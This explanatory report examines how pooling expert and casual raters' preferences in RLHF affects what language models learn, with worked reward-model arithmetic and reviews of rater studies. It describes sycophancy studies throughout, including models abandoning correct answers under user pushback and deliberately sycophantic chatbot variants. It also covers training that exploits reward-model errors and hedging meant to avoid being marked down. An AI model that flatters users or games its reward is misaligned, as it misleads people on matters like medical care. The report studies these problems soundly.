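# How a mix of expert and casual raters shapes what language models learn to say

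## How do people's ratings become a model's behaviour?

Companies that build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train their language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. Some raters are paid specialists who check answers carefully, while others are ordinary users who quickly click a button. Training pushes a model towards the kinds of answers its raters favour, so the mix of raters affects how much the model agrees with users, how much certainty it expresses and how readily it takes a definite position.

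Suppose a user with a cold writes that their mucus has turned green, that the infection must therefore be bacterial, and that they plan to ask for antibiotics. The reasoning is wrong because viral colds often turn mucus green too, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. The model produces two answers. One agrees and suggests how to raise the matter with a doctor. The other explains that green mucus doesn't show the infection is bacterial and lists the symptoms that would justify a visit. A physician with time to consult a guideline would very likely pick the correction. The user, reading on a phone, might well pick the answer that agrees, because it confirms what they thought and gives them something to do. They might also find the correction convincing and pick that instead. How often casual raters choose each answer has to be measured.

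### From predicting text to earning approval

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to predict the next word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which the model learns to finish with "right", "around" or "back". Nothing at this stage favours a true continuation over a common one, so if many web pages link green mucus to antibiotics, the model will learn to link them too.

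In the next step, supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the field for statisticians, developers do not stop there because good written answers are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is no single correct answer to copy. Most people also find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

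Developers therefore collect preference data, records of which of two or more answers a rater judged better. In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to many models, a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma", who had left office. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change and advised the user to check a current source. The rater preferred the longer reply. It was also correct and more cautious, and a single vote cannot show which of these qualities led the rater to choose it. Only many votes on varied pairs can separate their effects, and even then the effects may be hard to tell apart if correct answers in the data also tend to be long or cautious.

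During the later stages a model produces far more practice answers than people could read. Developers fit a reward model to stand in for the raters: typically a pre-trained language model whose final layer they replace with one that outputs a single number, a prediction of how highly raters would regard the answer. The usual link between those numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, then

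$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the agreeing answer about antibiotics has a score of 2 and the correcting answer has a score of 1, the formula predicts that raters will choose the agreeing answer about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training starts from the raters' choices and looks for the scores that make those choices most probable, so if 73 raters in 100 picked the agreeing answer, the fitted gap is about 1. Scores of 102 and 101 would fit equally well, because only the difference matters. A high score summarises how often the people in the pool chose one kind of answer over another, so it doesn't guarantee that the answer is true. The formula also treats all raters as if they shared one set of scores, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences in expertise and attention can bias the result.

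In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model is only an estimate, hard training against it can produce answers that score well because of its errors. To counter this, developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model's answers move away from those of the starting model, usually the version produced by supervised fine-tuning. Training then favours an unusual answer only if its extra reward exceeds the penalty.

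The strength of the penalty greatly affects how far training shifts the model's behaviour. Suppose the starting model gives the agreeing and the correcting answer equally often, and the agreeing one scores a point higher. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e$ raised to its score divided by the penalty strength, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. With a strength of 1, the trained model agrees with the user 73% of the time, which matches the split among the raters. With a strength of 0.1, the odds in favour of agreeing rise to about 22,000 to 1, so the model agrees practically every time even though roughly a quarter of the raters preferred the correcting answer. Researchers use the term "optimization pressure" for how far training or selection pushes a model towards high-scoring answers.

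Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model itself on raters' choices, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the answer raters chose relative to the one they rejected, again measured against the starting model. DPO is simpler to run, but Liu and colleagues note that it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so the raters' tastes influence the model more directly and no less strongly.

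At this stage, developers supplement human ratings with computer programs, which can check many answers in mathematics and coding, and with other AI models as judges. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* mentions problem-solving and theorem-proving data alongside human-preference data. Raters' preferences probably have the most influence where no program can check the answer, as with advice about a cold.

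### The signals and the people who supply them

Paired comparisons come mostly from hired workers, who follow written instructions, but users supply some as well. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT shows a user two responses and asks which one they prefer. A thumbs up or thumbs down also typically comes from a user, but the user is judging a single answer with no alternative to compare it with, and these ratings come only from people who choose to click. Someone who believes that green mucus calls for antibiotics, and who sees only an answer that agrees, has little reason to mark it down.

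A rubric breaks the judgement into listed criteria. For an answer about a cold, a physician might award points for explaining that viruses cause most colds and for naming warning signs, and deduct points for recommending antibiotics. Specialists are well suited to writing these criteria, and a cheaper worker or another model can then apply them to thousands of answers. A company can also choose between two versions of a model by comparing retention, the share of users who come back after a day or a month. Retention involves no judgement of any particular answer, but everyone who uses the product influences the choice, including people who have never rated anything.

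An expert rater is a person with relevant knowledge who takes the time to check an answer before judging it. A casual rater is a user or untrained worker who judges quickly and usually without checking. These labels combine knowledge, time spent, and whether the rater asked the question, which often don't go together. A physician who taps thumbs up between appointments has the knowledge but has not spent the time. A hired worker with no medical training, given twenty minutes and a search engine, may well catch the error about antibiotics. A hired worker who glances at the exchange for ten seconds has checked no more than the user has, but only the user holds the mistaken belief and is flattered when the answer agrees with it.

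The user who asked the question also has an advantage, because they know whether a suggested repair worked or whether an answer addressed what they meant, while an outside specialist can only guess. A study that finds a difference between "experts" and "users" may have picked up any of these factors, and the remedy depends on which. If the problem is haste, paying people to slow down could help without hiring specialists. Knowledge also varies by subject, and Liu and colleagues point out that the same rater can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others. The expert share, meaning the fraction of the training signal that comes from expert raters, is therefore best considered separately for each kind of question. A model could have a high expert share on tax law and almost none on quarrels between friends.

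### What laboratories disclose about their raters

The large developers say they draw on both expert and casual raters. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires, states that interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, the company's coding product, may be used in training, subject to users' privacy settings. It also states that "experienced professionals" helped create data representing real knowledge work. Creating data is a different job from rating answers, and OpenAI gives no figure for either. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if someone who has opted out of training clicks thumbs up or down, the whole conversation attached to that click may still be used for training.

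In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports hiring crowd workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but does not give their number or qualifications. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* also lists thumbs feedback and the chats that consumers allow the company to use as training data. The supply of these chats depends heavily on the default setting. Before September 2025, users had to switch on a setting to make their conversations available for training; since then, they have had to switch it off to prevent this, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Google trained the Gemini 3 Pro family partly on human-preference data and uses people's chats with Gemini Apps to train AI models, according to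 its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026).

The clearest public sign of a company changing its mix of raters came from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. In September 2025, it dismissed at least 500 generalist "AI tutors" and announced a tenfold increase in specialists (Reuters, *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors*, 2025). The plan may not have lasted. In June 2026, Miller reported in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* that the company had paused the specialist hiring.

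Cost is an obvious reason to ration specialists. For *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of how to detect false statements in medical answers, researchers recruited general practitioners as adjudicators at $130 an hour. The employees who made the first pass, including students in medical training, earned from just over $18 an hour. A user's thumbs up costs the developer almost nothing.

None of these disclosures gives proportions, and the expert share in commercial models is mostly secret. This is partly because the EU's template covers whether a developer used a type of source but not how much, as Maynard observes in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*. Compliance is also patchy. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave the summaries it assessed mostly C grades for transparency and lower ones for usefulness.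 *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on 100 indicators, including their sources of human-made data and their instructions to data workers, found an average of about 41 points, down from 58 a year earlier, although the indicators changed in between. Developers' technical reports also often justify the choice of raters only in part or not at all, according to Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), which examines whether raters extend the designers' own judgement, supply evidence or hold some authority of their own.

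Much of the published detail on how raters are recruited dates from the early years of RLHF. Lodoen and Orchard recount that OpenAI once selected workers who agreed with one another often (76% of the time), while Anthropic looked for strong writers and saw 63% agreement. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Selecting for agreement also produces a pool of like-minded raters, who need not be right. These early practices are a poor guide to who rates answers in 2026.

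### Sycophancy, boldness and hedging

The concern about the mix of raters involves three behaviours, and the user with the cold could meet any of them. Sycophancy is endorsing or flattering the user's view when accuracy or sound judgement requires a different response, as in "You're right, green mucus means you need antibiotics." Boldness is stating claims with more certainty, or making more of them, than the evidence warrants, as in "This is a virus, and you'll be well by Friday." Hedging is qualifying or withholding a commitment, as in "It could be viral or bacterial, so you may or may not need treatment." A model that cannot examine the patient has good reason for some doubt, so this hedge may be honest. It may also be a way to avoid giving raters anything to mark down, and readers cannot tell which from the wording alone.

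Of the three, sycophancy has been studied the most, and researchers agree least about what it means. Most AI researchers now use the word for a pattern in a model's output, regardless of motive, although in ordinary English it implies a self-interested flatterer. Some count only cases where the model abandons a correct answer. Others include excessive reassurance, or any shift towards the user's opinion that is larger than the user's evidence justifies. Under that last definition, a model that moves a little towards a user's opinion may be reasoning well, because the user's statement can be evidence.

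*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of 70 papers and a survey in which 106 researchers rated 24 descriptions of model behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). About 94% of the researchers agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but their ratings of particular behaviours diverged widely. The reliability of a single expert's rating was only 0.18, where 1 means perfect consistency, though the average across all 106 was very stable. The researchers rated switching from a correct to an incorrect position after a user objects as the most sycophantic behaviour. Unwarranted praise also scored high, at 1.74. Deference conveyed only through tone scored 0.21, close to neutral.

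The survey also shows that the three behaviours overlap. On average, the experts counted one of the 24 items, hedging in ways that favour the user's leaning, as sycophantic. Another item described a model that matches its confidence to the user's certainty whatever the evidence, which would be both bold and sycophantic with a very certain user. Of the experts, 89% also named RLHF or preference learning as the primary cause of sycophancy. This is informed opinion and can't replace an experiment, but it fits the most public case, OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025.

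How a test defines sycophancy affects which models look sycophantic. Ye and colleagues compare two published tests. SycEval, which measures whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, ranked Gemini the most sycophantic model it covered. ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and indirectness in answers to personal questions, ranked it the least sycophantic.

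## What do expert and casual raters disagree about?

A fair comparison requires asking expert and casual raters the same question about the same answers. Little public data allows this. In PRISM, the dataset behind the example about the South African president, only one person rates each conversation. HelpSteer2, another public dataset, was released with average scores and no record of who gave which score. Jha (2026) tried to use both datasets in *Whose Gold?*, a study of what changes when researchers swap one pool of raters for another, but neither was usable. The remaining evidence comes from a test inside a Chinese AI company, one large public dataset and some mostly small medical studies.

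### The same pairs, judged by both groups

The company test appears in an appendix to *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), a paper on making reward models more reliable. It used 209 prompts on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics, each with two answers from the model Baichuan2-13B. The expert group were highly educated employees who had gone through several rounds of annotation training, and the external group were members of the general public. Each group marked the first answer as better than, equal to or worse than the second.

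The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group preferred an answer and the other called it a tie, so most of the disagreement was about whether either answer was better. The experts here were trained annotators and not necessarily specialists in each subject, so the test probably measures the effects of practice and care more than knowledge.

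The same appendix compares both groups with GPT-4 on 85 examples, which staff picked mainly because the two human groups had disagreed on them. GPT-4 sided with the experts more often, matching them 64% of the time and the external group 44% of the time. This sample leaves out most of the easy cases, so the 64% isn't comparable to the earlier 70%. Yan and colleagues put the two figures side by side in the main text, which makes it look as if AI raters agree with experts less often than the public does.

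MultiPref, the public dataset, is about fifty times larger. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it contains 10,461 pairs of answers to 5,323 prompts. Four raters from a pool of 227 people judged each pair. Two of the four hold a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two are ordinary crowdworkers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports low agreement across all raters, with a weighted kappa of 0.268, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters clearly diverged over which answer was better in about 39% of the pairs.

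Jha separated the experts from the crowdworkers. The two experts on a pair disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, so there is often no single expert verdict to compare with the crowdworkers' verdict. Jha's main analysis therefore keeps only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. Even on these pairs, the two groups gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Across the whole MultiPref dataset, the rate of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for settling split votes.

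Much of that 9.2% could be chance, because each group's verdict comes from only two people. If all four raters came from one pool, with no difference in expertise, and each had a 65% chance of choosing the first answer, a 15% chance of choosing the second and a 20% chance of calling a tie, any two would agree about 49% of the time, much like MultiPref's experts. If those four raters were split into two pairs, then among the cases where each pair was unanimous, the pairs would still give different verdicts about 23% of the time and pick opposite winners about 8% of the time. Real questions vary in how contested they are, so these figures illustrate the effect rather than estimate its size. A better test would be to shuffle MultiPref's four raters into random pairs and check whether the conflict shrinks, but Jha does not report one.

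For MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, the benchmark's creators and recruited experts voted on the same answers. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, they differed on 30.5%, including 8.5% where they chose opposite winners. These two well-informed groups chose opposite winners about as often as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did.

Some evidence suggests that expert and casual raters differ systematically. Jha had three AI models judge a sample of MultiPref pairs, and all three matched the casual raters' majority more often than the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. If the two groups were interchangeable, the judges should have matched both equally often. The gap is small, and Jha withdrew the only proposed explanation after the data contradicted it. The choice of group did not affect the ranking of the six models in the dataset, because individual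 disagreements largely cancelled out in the averages. But Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range of scores, changing the raters would alter the order 86% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of MultiPref's disagreements by hand, allowing more than one cause for each. Length was the most common cause, at 38%. In one case, raters disagreed over whether a 356-word or a 53-word reply was better for someone choosing between a gold and a silver necklace. Formatting and ambiguous requests each played a part in 20% of disagreements. Only 14% involved factual errors or broken output.

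Another 14% came from differences in aesthetic taste, as with two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". This is the closest thing here to evidence on creative writing, but it can't show whether professional writers favour different work from everyone else, because Zhang and colleagues did not separate experts from crowdworkers. For the same reason, their other categories only show what people disagree about in general. A preference for short answers, for example, may have little to do with expertise.

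### Specialists and lay readers on medical answers

Medicine is a better place to look for an effect of raters' knowledge, since a medical answer can be wrong in ways a patient can't notice. For *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated the same chatbot answers to patient-style questions. The physicians' scores clearly separated the models. They rated ChatGPT best for accuracy, completeness and advice on urgency, and gave it the lowest score for potential harm. The laypeople gave all the models similarly good marks. They didn't favour worse answers, but their ratings would have given a developer little help in identifying the better model.

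The same study found a possible conflict between completeness and clarity. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians scored them higher for accuracy and completeness. For Gemini's answers, higher accuracy scores from physicians went with more trust from laypeople. Both correlations rest on very few raters. Most of the physicians were residents and the laypeople averaged about 25 years old, so the results may not apply to older or sicker patients.

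In a larger comparison, *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collected replies from clinicians and AI models to 59 real messages that patients had sent their doctors, taken from health records at Stanford. Six clinicians scored the replies for information quality and empathy, and 30 volunteers from a research registry said how satisfied they were. The volunteers gave the AI replies an average of 3.96 out of 5 and the clinicians' replies 3.05. The AI replies were nearly six times as long, at about 1,470 characters against 250. Longer replies from clinicians satisfied the volunteers more, perhaps because very short ones seemed curt, but length made no detectable difference among the AI replies.

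Kim and colleagues conclude that satisfaction did not necessarily match the clinicians' view of quality, because satisfaction with the AI was highest for cardiology questions while quality and empathy scores were highest for endocrinology. This is weak evidence, since satisfaction was 4.09 for cardiology and 4.00 for endocrinology, a difference well within the margin of error. The two groups also answered different questions. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), too, experts scored accuracy, style and precision, while patients scored trust, comprehension and emotional tone. Trust and accuracy scores could differ even if doctors and patients would agree fully when asked the same question.

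*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), a study of emotional support, comes closest to measuring what lay raters overlook. Chi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice. It answered each post once in its default manner, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. They then compared how much the replies soothed the person, reframed the situation and endorsed the person's own account of what happened and who was to blame. Friend-style replies endorsed more and reframed less than the default ones. Therapist-style replies did the reverse, though they soothed at least as much.

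Two raters from a university counselling programme coded 60 of the replies for these behaviours. Ninety-four lay raters, all American adults, coded the same replies and 30 more, with about three people coding each reply. By majority vote, the lay raters caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had marked, or 60%, with an uncertainty range of 42% to 75%. They caught a much larger share of soothing, 86%. The lay raters rated the three kinds of reply about equally helpful: 2.87 out of 4 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the default.

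Both trained raters agreed on the 30 instances, so the lay raters were missing some of the plainer examples. Vanity can't explain this, since the lay raters were reading about other people's troubles. The result doesn't show that experts would have rated the answers differently overall, because the trained raters never scored helpfulness. The trained raters also agreed with each other only moderately about endorsement (a kappa of 0.40, against 0.80 for soothing), so it is hard to recognise even with training. And endorsement can be the right response, for instance when someone really has treated the user badly. Chi and colleagues do establish that a high helpfulness rating from the public is a poor guide to whether a reply took the user's side.

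### What earns casual approval

The raters in those studies judged answers to other people's questions, whereas a user who clicks thumbs up is judging an answer to their own question, often about their own opinions or conduct. Two recent sets of experiments put people in the user's position.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, built four versions of a chatbot from GPT-5.4-mini by changing only its standing instructions. The objective version had to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason to reconsider. The soft-sycophantic version looked for reasons the user might be right and disagreed only gently. The hard-sycophantic version put agreement ahead of accuracy. The baseline had no special instructions.

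All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with no user opinions in it, so the instructions had not changed what the model knew. Naveed and Fain also gave each version questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and had a simulated user repeatedly challenge its answers and back a different one. The objective version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the baseline with 59.6%, the soft-sycophantic version with 44.7% and the hard-sycophantic version with 8.7%. The baseline already tended to agree with users. On two-option opinion questions, it matched the user's view 71.7% of the time, while a neutral model would do so about half the time. The objective version matched the user's view 54.8% of the time and the hard-sycophantic version 89.5%.

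In the first user study, 200 people each discussed content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one randomly assigned version of the chatbot. They then rated it on five-point scales. After statistical adjustment, the objective version scored 0.78 points below the baseline for respect, 0.64 below for satisfaction and 0.52 below for trust. It also scored significantly below both sycophantic versions for respect and satisfaction.

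However, neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the already agreeable baseline on any of the three measures. The baseline had the highest average satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26) of all four versions.

Participants changed their opinion ratings in roughly 37% of discussions, whichever version they spoke to. They lost confidence in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the baseline, although the overall test for this effect narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Losing some confidence can be a sensible response to a good objection, but it may also be unpleasant, which would help to explain the lower ratings.

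In the second study, 198 other people drafted two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about a noisy neighbour, and revised them after feedback from their assigned version. Those with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the baseline. Drafts improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on an AI grader's scale of 0 to 5. Final quality did not differ significantly between the versions, so the stricter feedback had no measurable benefit, at least on simple emails.

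Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and the discussion topics had no correct answers, so the study doesn't show anyone rejecting a true answer in favour of a false one. The instructions also changed the chatbot's manner, not just its willingness to agree, so people may have rated the objective version lower because of how it disagreed.

Experiments on personal advice help with that last problem. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 2,405 participants in total. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum, where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the other users. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their own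 past.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. Where Cheng and colleagues gave percentages for trust and future use, people reported 6% to 9% more trust and were 13% more willing to use the model again. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. One experiment varied tone separately, using warm and machine-like versions of each reply, and found no significant difference in the quality ratings. This suggests that people mainly liked the agreement itself, at least in this setting.

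Cheng and colleagues found a reward for sycophancy and Naveed and Fain found none beyond the baseline, but the two studies made different comparisons. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, the non-sycophantic chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to a preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues released in 2025 under the same title. Each participant talked to and rated either that chatbot or the sycophantic one, so the experiment compared condemnation with support. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Both studies' results are consistent with people marking a chatbot down for opposing them but giving it little extra credit for flattery once it is on their side.

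Neither study included expert raters, so they don't show how far experts would have differed. The Reddit disputes suggest that expertise may not be the main issue. The people who had found the posters in the wrong were forum users with no special training. Cheng and colleagues' participants differed from them in being asked to see themselves as the person being judged. A developer could perhaps reduce this bias by asking uninvolved people, who need not be specialists, to rate the same answers.

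### Experts disagree too, and users know things experts don't

Replacing casual raters with experts would not produce one clear standard, because experts often disagree among themselves, in the medical studies as in MultiPref. In *The Persona Paradox* (2026), clinicians ranked answers from models told to act as medical staff or given other roles. They agreed moderately on which answers were safer (a kappa of 0.43), but reported low confidence in 95.9% of their judgements about how well the models justified their triage decisions. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, which deals with emergency care, consistency among expert raters was close to zero for completeness and length, and slightly below zero for clarity and empathy. These figures are low partly because the raters approved of most answers, which left little variation in the scores for them to agree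 on.

A specialist in a hurry has to rely on the same cues as anyone else, such as length, layout and apparent thoroughness. Some of those cues may sway experts even when they take their time. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, three physiotherapists scored an AI answer of about 290 words and a human answer of about 55. Their median score for comprehensiveness was 5 for the AI answer and 2 for the human one, which is unsurprising given the difference in length. They also rated the AI answer higher for clinical accuracy, 3 against 2. It may have been more accurate, or the extra detail may have made it seem so, and one pair of answers is not enough to tell which.

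Expert and casual raters mostly agree about warmth. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that AI replies scored about one standard deviation higher than physicians' replies for empathy. The raters included patients, clinicians and third parties. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* studied explanations written for families of intensive care patients. Healthcare workers and other people both rated physician-edited AI drafts 1.1 points higher for empathy than texts by physicians alone, but the gain in medical validity was only 0.3 points.

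Even so, people can approve of a text without being willing to rely on it, and a preference vote between two answers records only their approval. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), ordinary users and licensed therapists judged answers to mental health questions, and the AI answers scored higher than those written by therapists on every measure. Yet the therapists were reluctant to recommend AI for anything beyond general information, and the participants still preferred to seek help from a human.

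Casual raters can also be quite accurate as a group when the task is narrow. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowdworkers labelled German TikTok comments for hate speech, and an independent expert relabelled 120 of them without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority 88.3% of the time, and 96.3% of the time when the crowd was unanimous. Labelling hate speech differs from rating AI answers because everything the rater needs is in a short comment. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed whether AI replies supported people's control over their own decisions. Here, however, an individual's scores agreed only weakly with the average of the others (0.32, where 1 is perfect), and the researchers suspected that the crowdworkers lacked knowledge or time.

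The user is the better judge of clarity, because whether an answer is easy to follow depends on the person reading it. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients asking about weight-loss surgery scored the length of each reply on a scale where 3 was ideal. Physicians' replies averaged 2.4, a little too short, and AI replies averaged 3.4, a little too long. The patients found both kinds very clear (4.6 and 4.8 out of 5) but thought the AI replies were much more complete (4.5 against 3.4). Patients can reliably report that a reply left their question unanswered, but they are much less able to notice that it left out a risk they had never heard of.

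The table below sets out what each group appears to reward.

| Dimension | Expert raters | Casual raters | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Reward accuracy and can separate better models from worse ones | Often give similar marks to answers of different accuracy | Limited: the clearest comparison, *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had 15 raters |
| Completeness | Reward fuller answers | Also reward fuller answers, perhaps until they become hard to follow | Moderate for the shared preference, weak for the limit |
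| Length and format | Often favour longer answers, with wide differences in taste | Dislike very short replies, with wide differences in taste | Good that length matters, weak that the groups differ |
| Warmth | Reward it | Reward it | Moderate: several medical studies agree |
| Siding with the user | Notice it more often, but whether they mark it down is largely untested | Prefer support to opposition, with no clear gain from extra flattery | Good for casual raters, from randomised experiments; weak for experts |
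| Clarity | Have to guess what a reader will understand | Reward what they themselves can follow | Users are the authority on their own understanding; data on experts are weak |
| Creative style | Unknown | Follow personal taste | Very weak: Zhang and colleagues do not separate the groups |

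## What does a model learn when the two groups' ratings are pooled?

A standard reward model is trained on votes with no record of who cast them. If 100 physicians and 900 users have compared two answers about green mucus, the model is fitted to 1,000 votes that all look alike. The result can be calculated by hand.

Suppose experts choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 10% of the time, and casual raters choose it 65% of the time. These percentages and the results calculated from them below are hypothetical. In MultiPref, the two groups usually disagreed much less than this.

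### Counting votes and averaging scores

If $w$ is the expert share, the proportion of pooled votes for the agreeing answer is

$$p = 0.10\,w + 0.65\,(1-w)$$

With no experts, agreement wins 65% of the votes, and each percentage point of expert share lowers that by 0.55 points. Agreement keeps its majority until the expert share reaches 0.15/0.55, or about 27%. The experts can overrule a much larger group because they are more united. Their vote is 40 points from an even split, while the casual raters' is only 15.

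At an expert share of 10%, agreement wins 59.5% of the votes, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a score gap of 0.38 in favour of agreeing. Fitted separately, the experts' votes would give a gap of −2.20 and the casual raters' votes +0.62, so the pooled gap matches neither group. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the imaginary person whose tastes best fit the combined votes a "mythical user".

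The pooled score also hides the disagreement between the groups. A single group whose members were all mildly inclined to agree would produce the same 0.38. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) makes this point about reward models in general, and adds that some votes may come from people who have no real opinion about the answers. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small score gap indicates that raters disagree. On MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the gaps from ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models identified contested pairs slightly worse than chance (0.44 to 0.49, where chance is 0.5).

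A developer who knows which group cast each vote can fit two reward models and average their scores, weighting each group by its share. The averaged gap is then

$$g = -2.20\,w + 0.62\,(1-w)$$

which reaches zero at an expert share of about 22%. The threshold is lower because the Bradley-Terry formula stretches lopsided votes. Moving from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the gap, but moving from 89% to 99% adds about 2.5. Near-unanimous groups therefore count for more when scores are averaged than when votes are counted. If experts chose the agreeing answer only 1% of the time, the threshold for pooled votes would fall slightly, to 23%, while the threshold for averaged scores would fall to 12%.

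Whether a group deserves that extra weight depends on why its members agree. Liu and colleagues describe models in which each rater has a reliability parameter that multiplies the score gap, so a careless rater's votes split closer to 50–50 than those of a careful rater with the same underlying view. Averaging the fitted scores therefore gives careful raters more weight. But members can agree because they share a mistake. Very lopsided votes are also hard to measure, because a few misclicks can raise the minority share from 1% to 2% and move the fitted score by 0.7.

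Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue that averaging rewards is the natural way to serve a varied population with one model, but they prove that anonymous votes do not contain enough information to do it. They also say that giving some people more weight than others needs strong justification. Equal weighting is a reasonable default for questions of taste, but expertise may justify unequal weights on factual questions. For example, green mucus is not a sign of bacteria, even if most raters believe it is.

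### How training enlarges a small majority

The vote decides which way training pushes, and the optimization pressure decides how far. Suppose the starting model agrees with the user 30% of the time and corrects them otherwise. Under exact optimization, the odds of agreeing after training are

$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times e^{\beta g}$$

where $g$ is the score gap and $\beta$ is the optimization strength, equal to 1 divided by the penalty strength. The table uses $\beta = 5$, a penalty strength of 0.2.

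| Expert share | Pooled votes for agreeing | Agreement after training on pooled votes | Agreement after training on averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 59.5% | 75% | 70% |
| 20% | 54% | 49% | 36% |
| 25% | 51% | 35% | 22% |
| 30% | 48.5% | 24% | 12% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 3% | 1% |

Raising the expert share from 10% to 50% moves the vote by 22 points and the model's behaviour by 72. At an expert share of 25%, pooling the votes raises agreement from 30%, while averaging the groups' scores lowers it. Stronger optimization doesn't change the expert share at which each method's effect reverses direction, but it makes the shift around that point more abrupt.

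### A third answer and the Borda count

A reward model can match the pooled vote exactly when there are only two possible answers, but generally not when there are many, as with real prompts. Shirali and colleagues prove that when each group follows its own Bradley-Terry model, the pooled ratings generally don't follow any single Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose one of the answers about the cold hedges, saying only that the infection could be viral or bacterial. Experts rate it midway between the other two. Casual raters dislike it and almost always choose another answer. With an expert share of 25%, the votes might be as follows.

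| Comparison | Experts | Casual raters | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing preferred to correcting | 10% | 65% | 51% |
| Agreeing preferred to hedging | 25% | 93% | 76% |
| Correcting preferred to hedging | 75% | 88% | 84% |

No set of three scores reproduces the last column. The two comparisons with the hedging answer imply that raters would choose agreeing over correcting 37% of the time, but they do so 51% of the time. The fitting procedure instead adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. If raters compare every pair equally often, the answer with the most wins gets the highest score.

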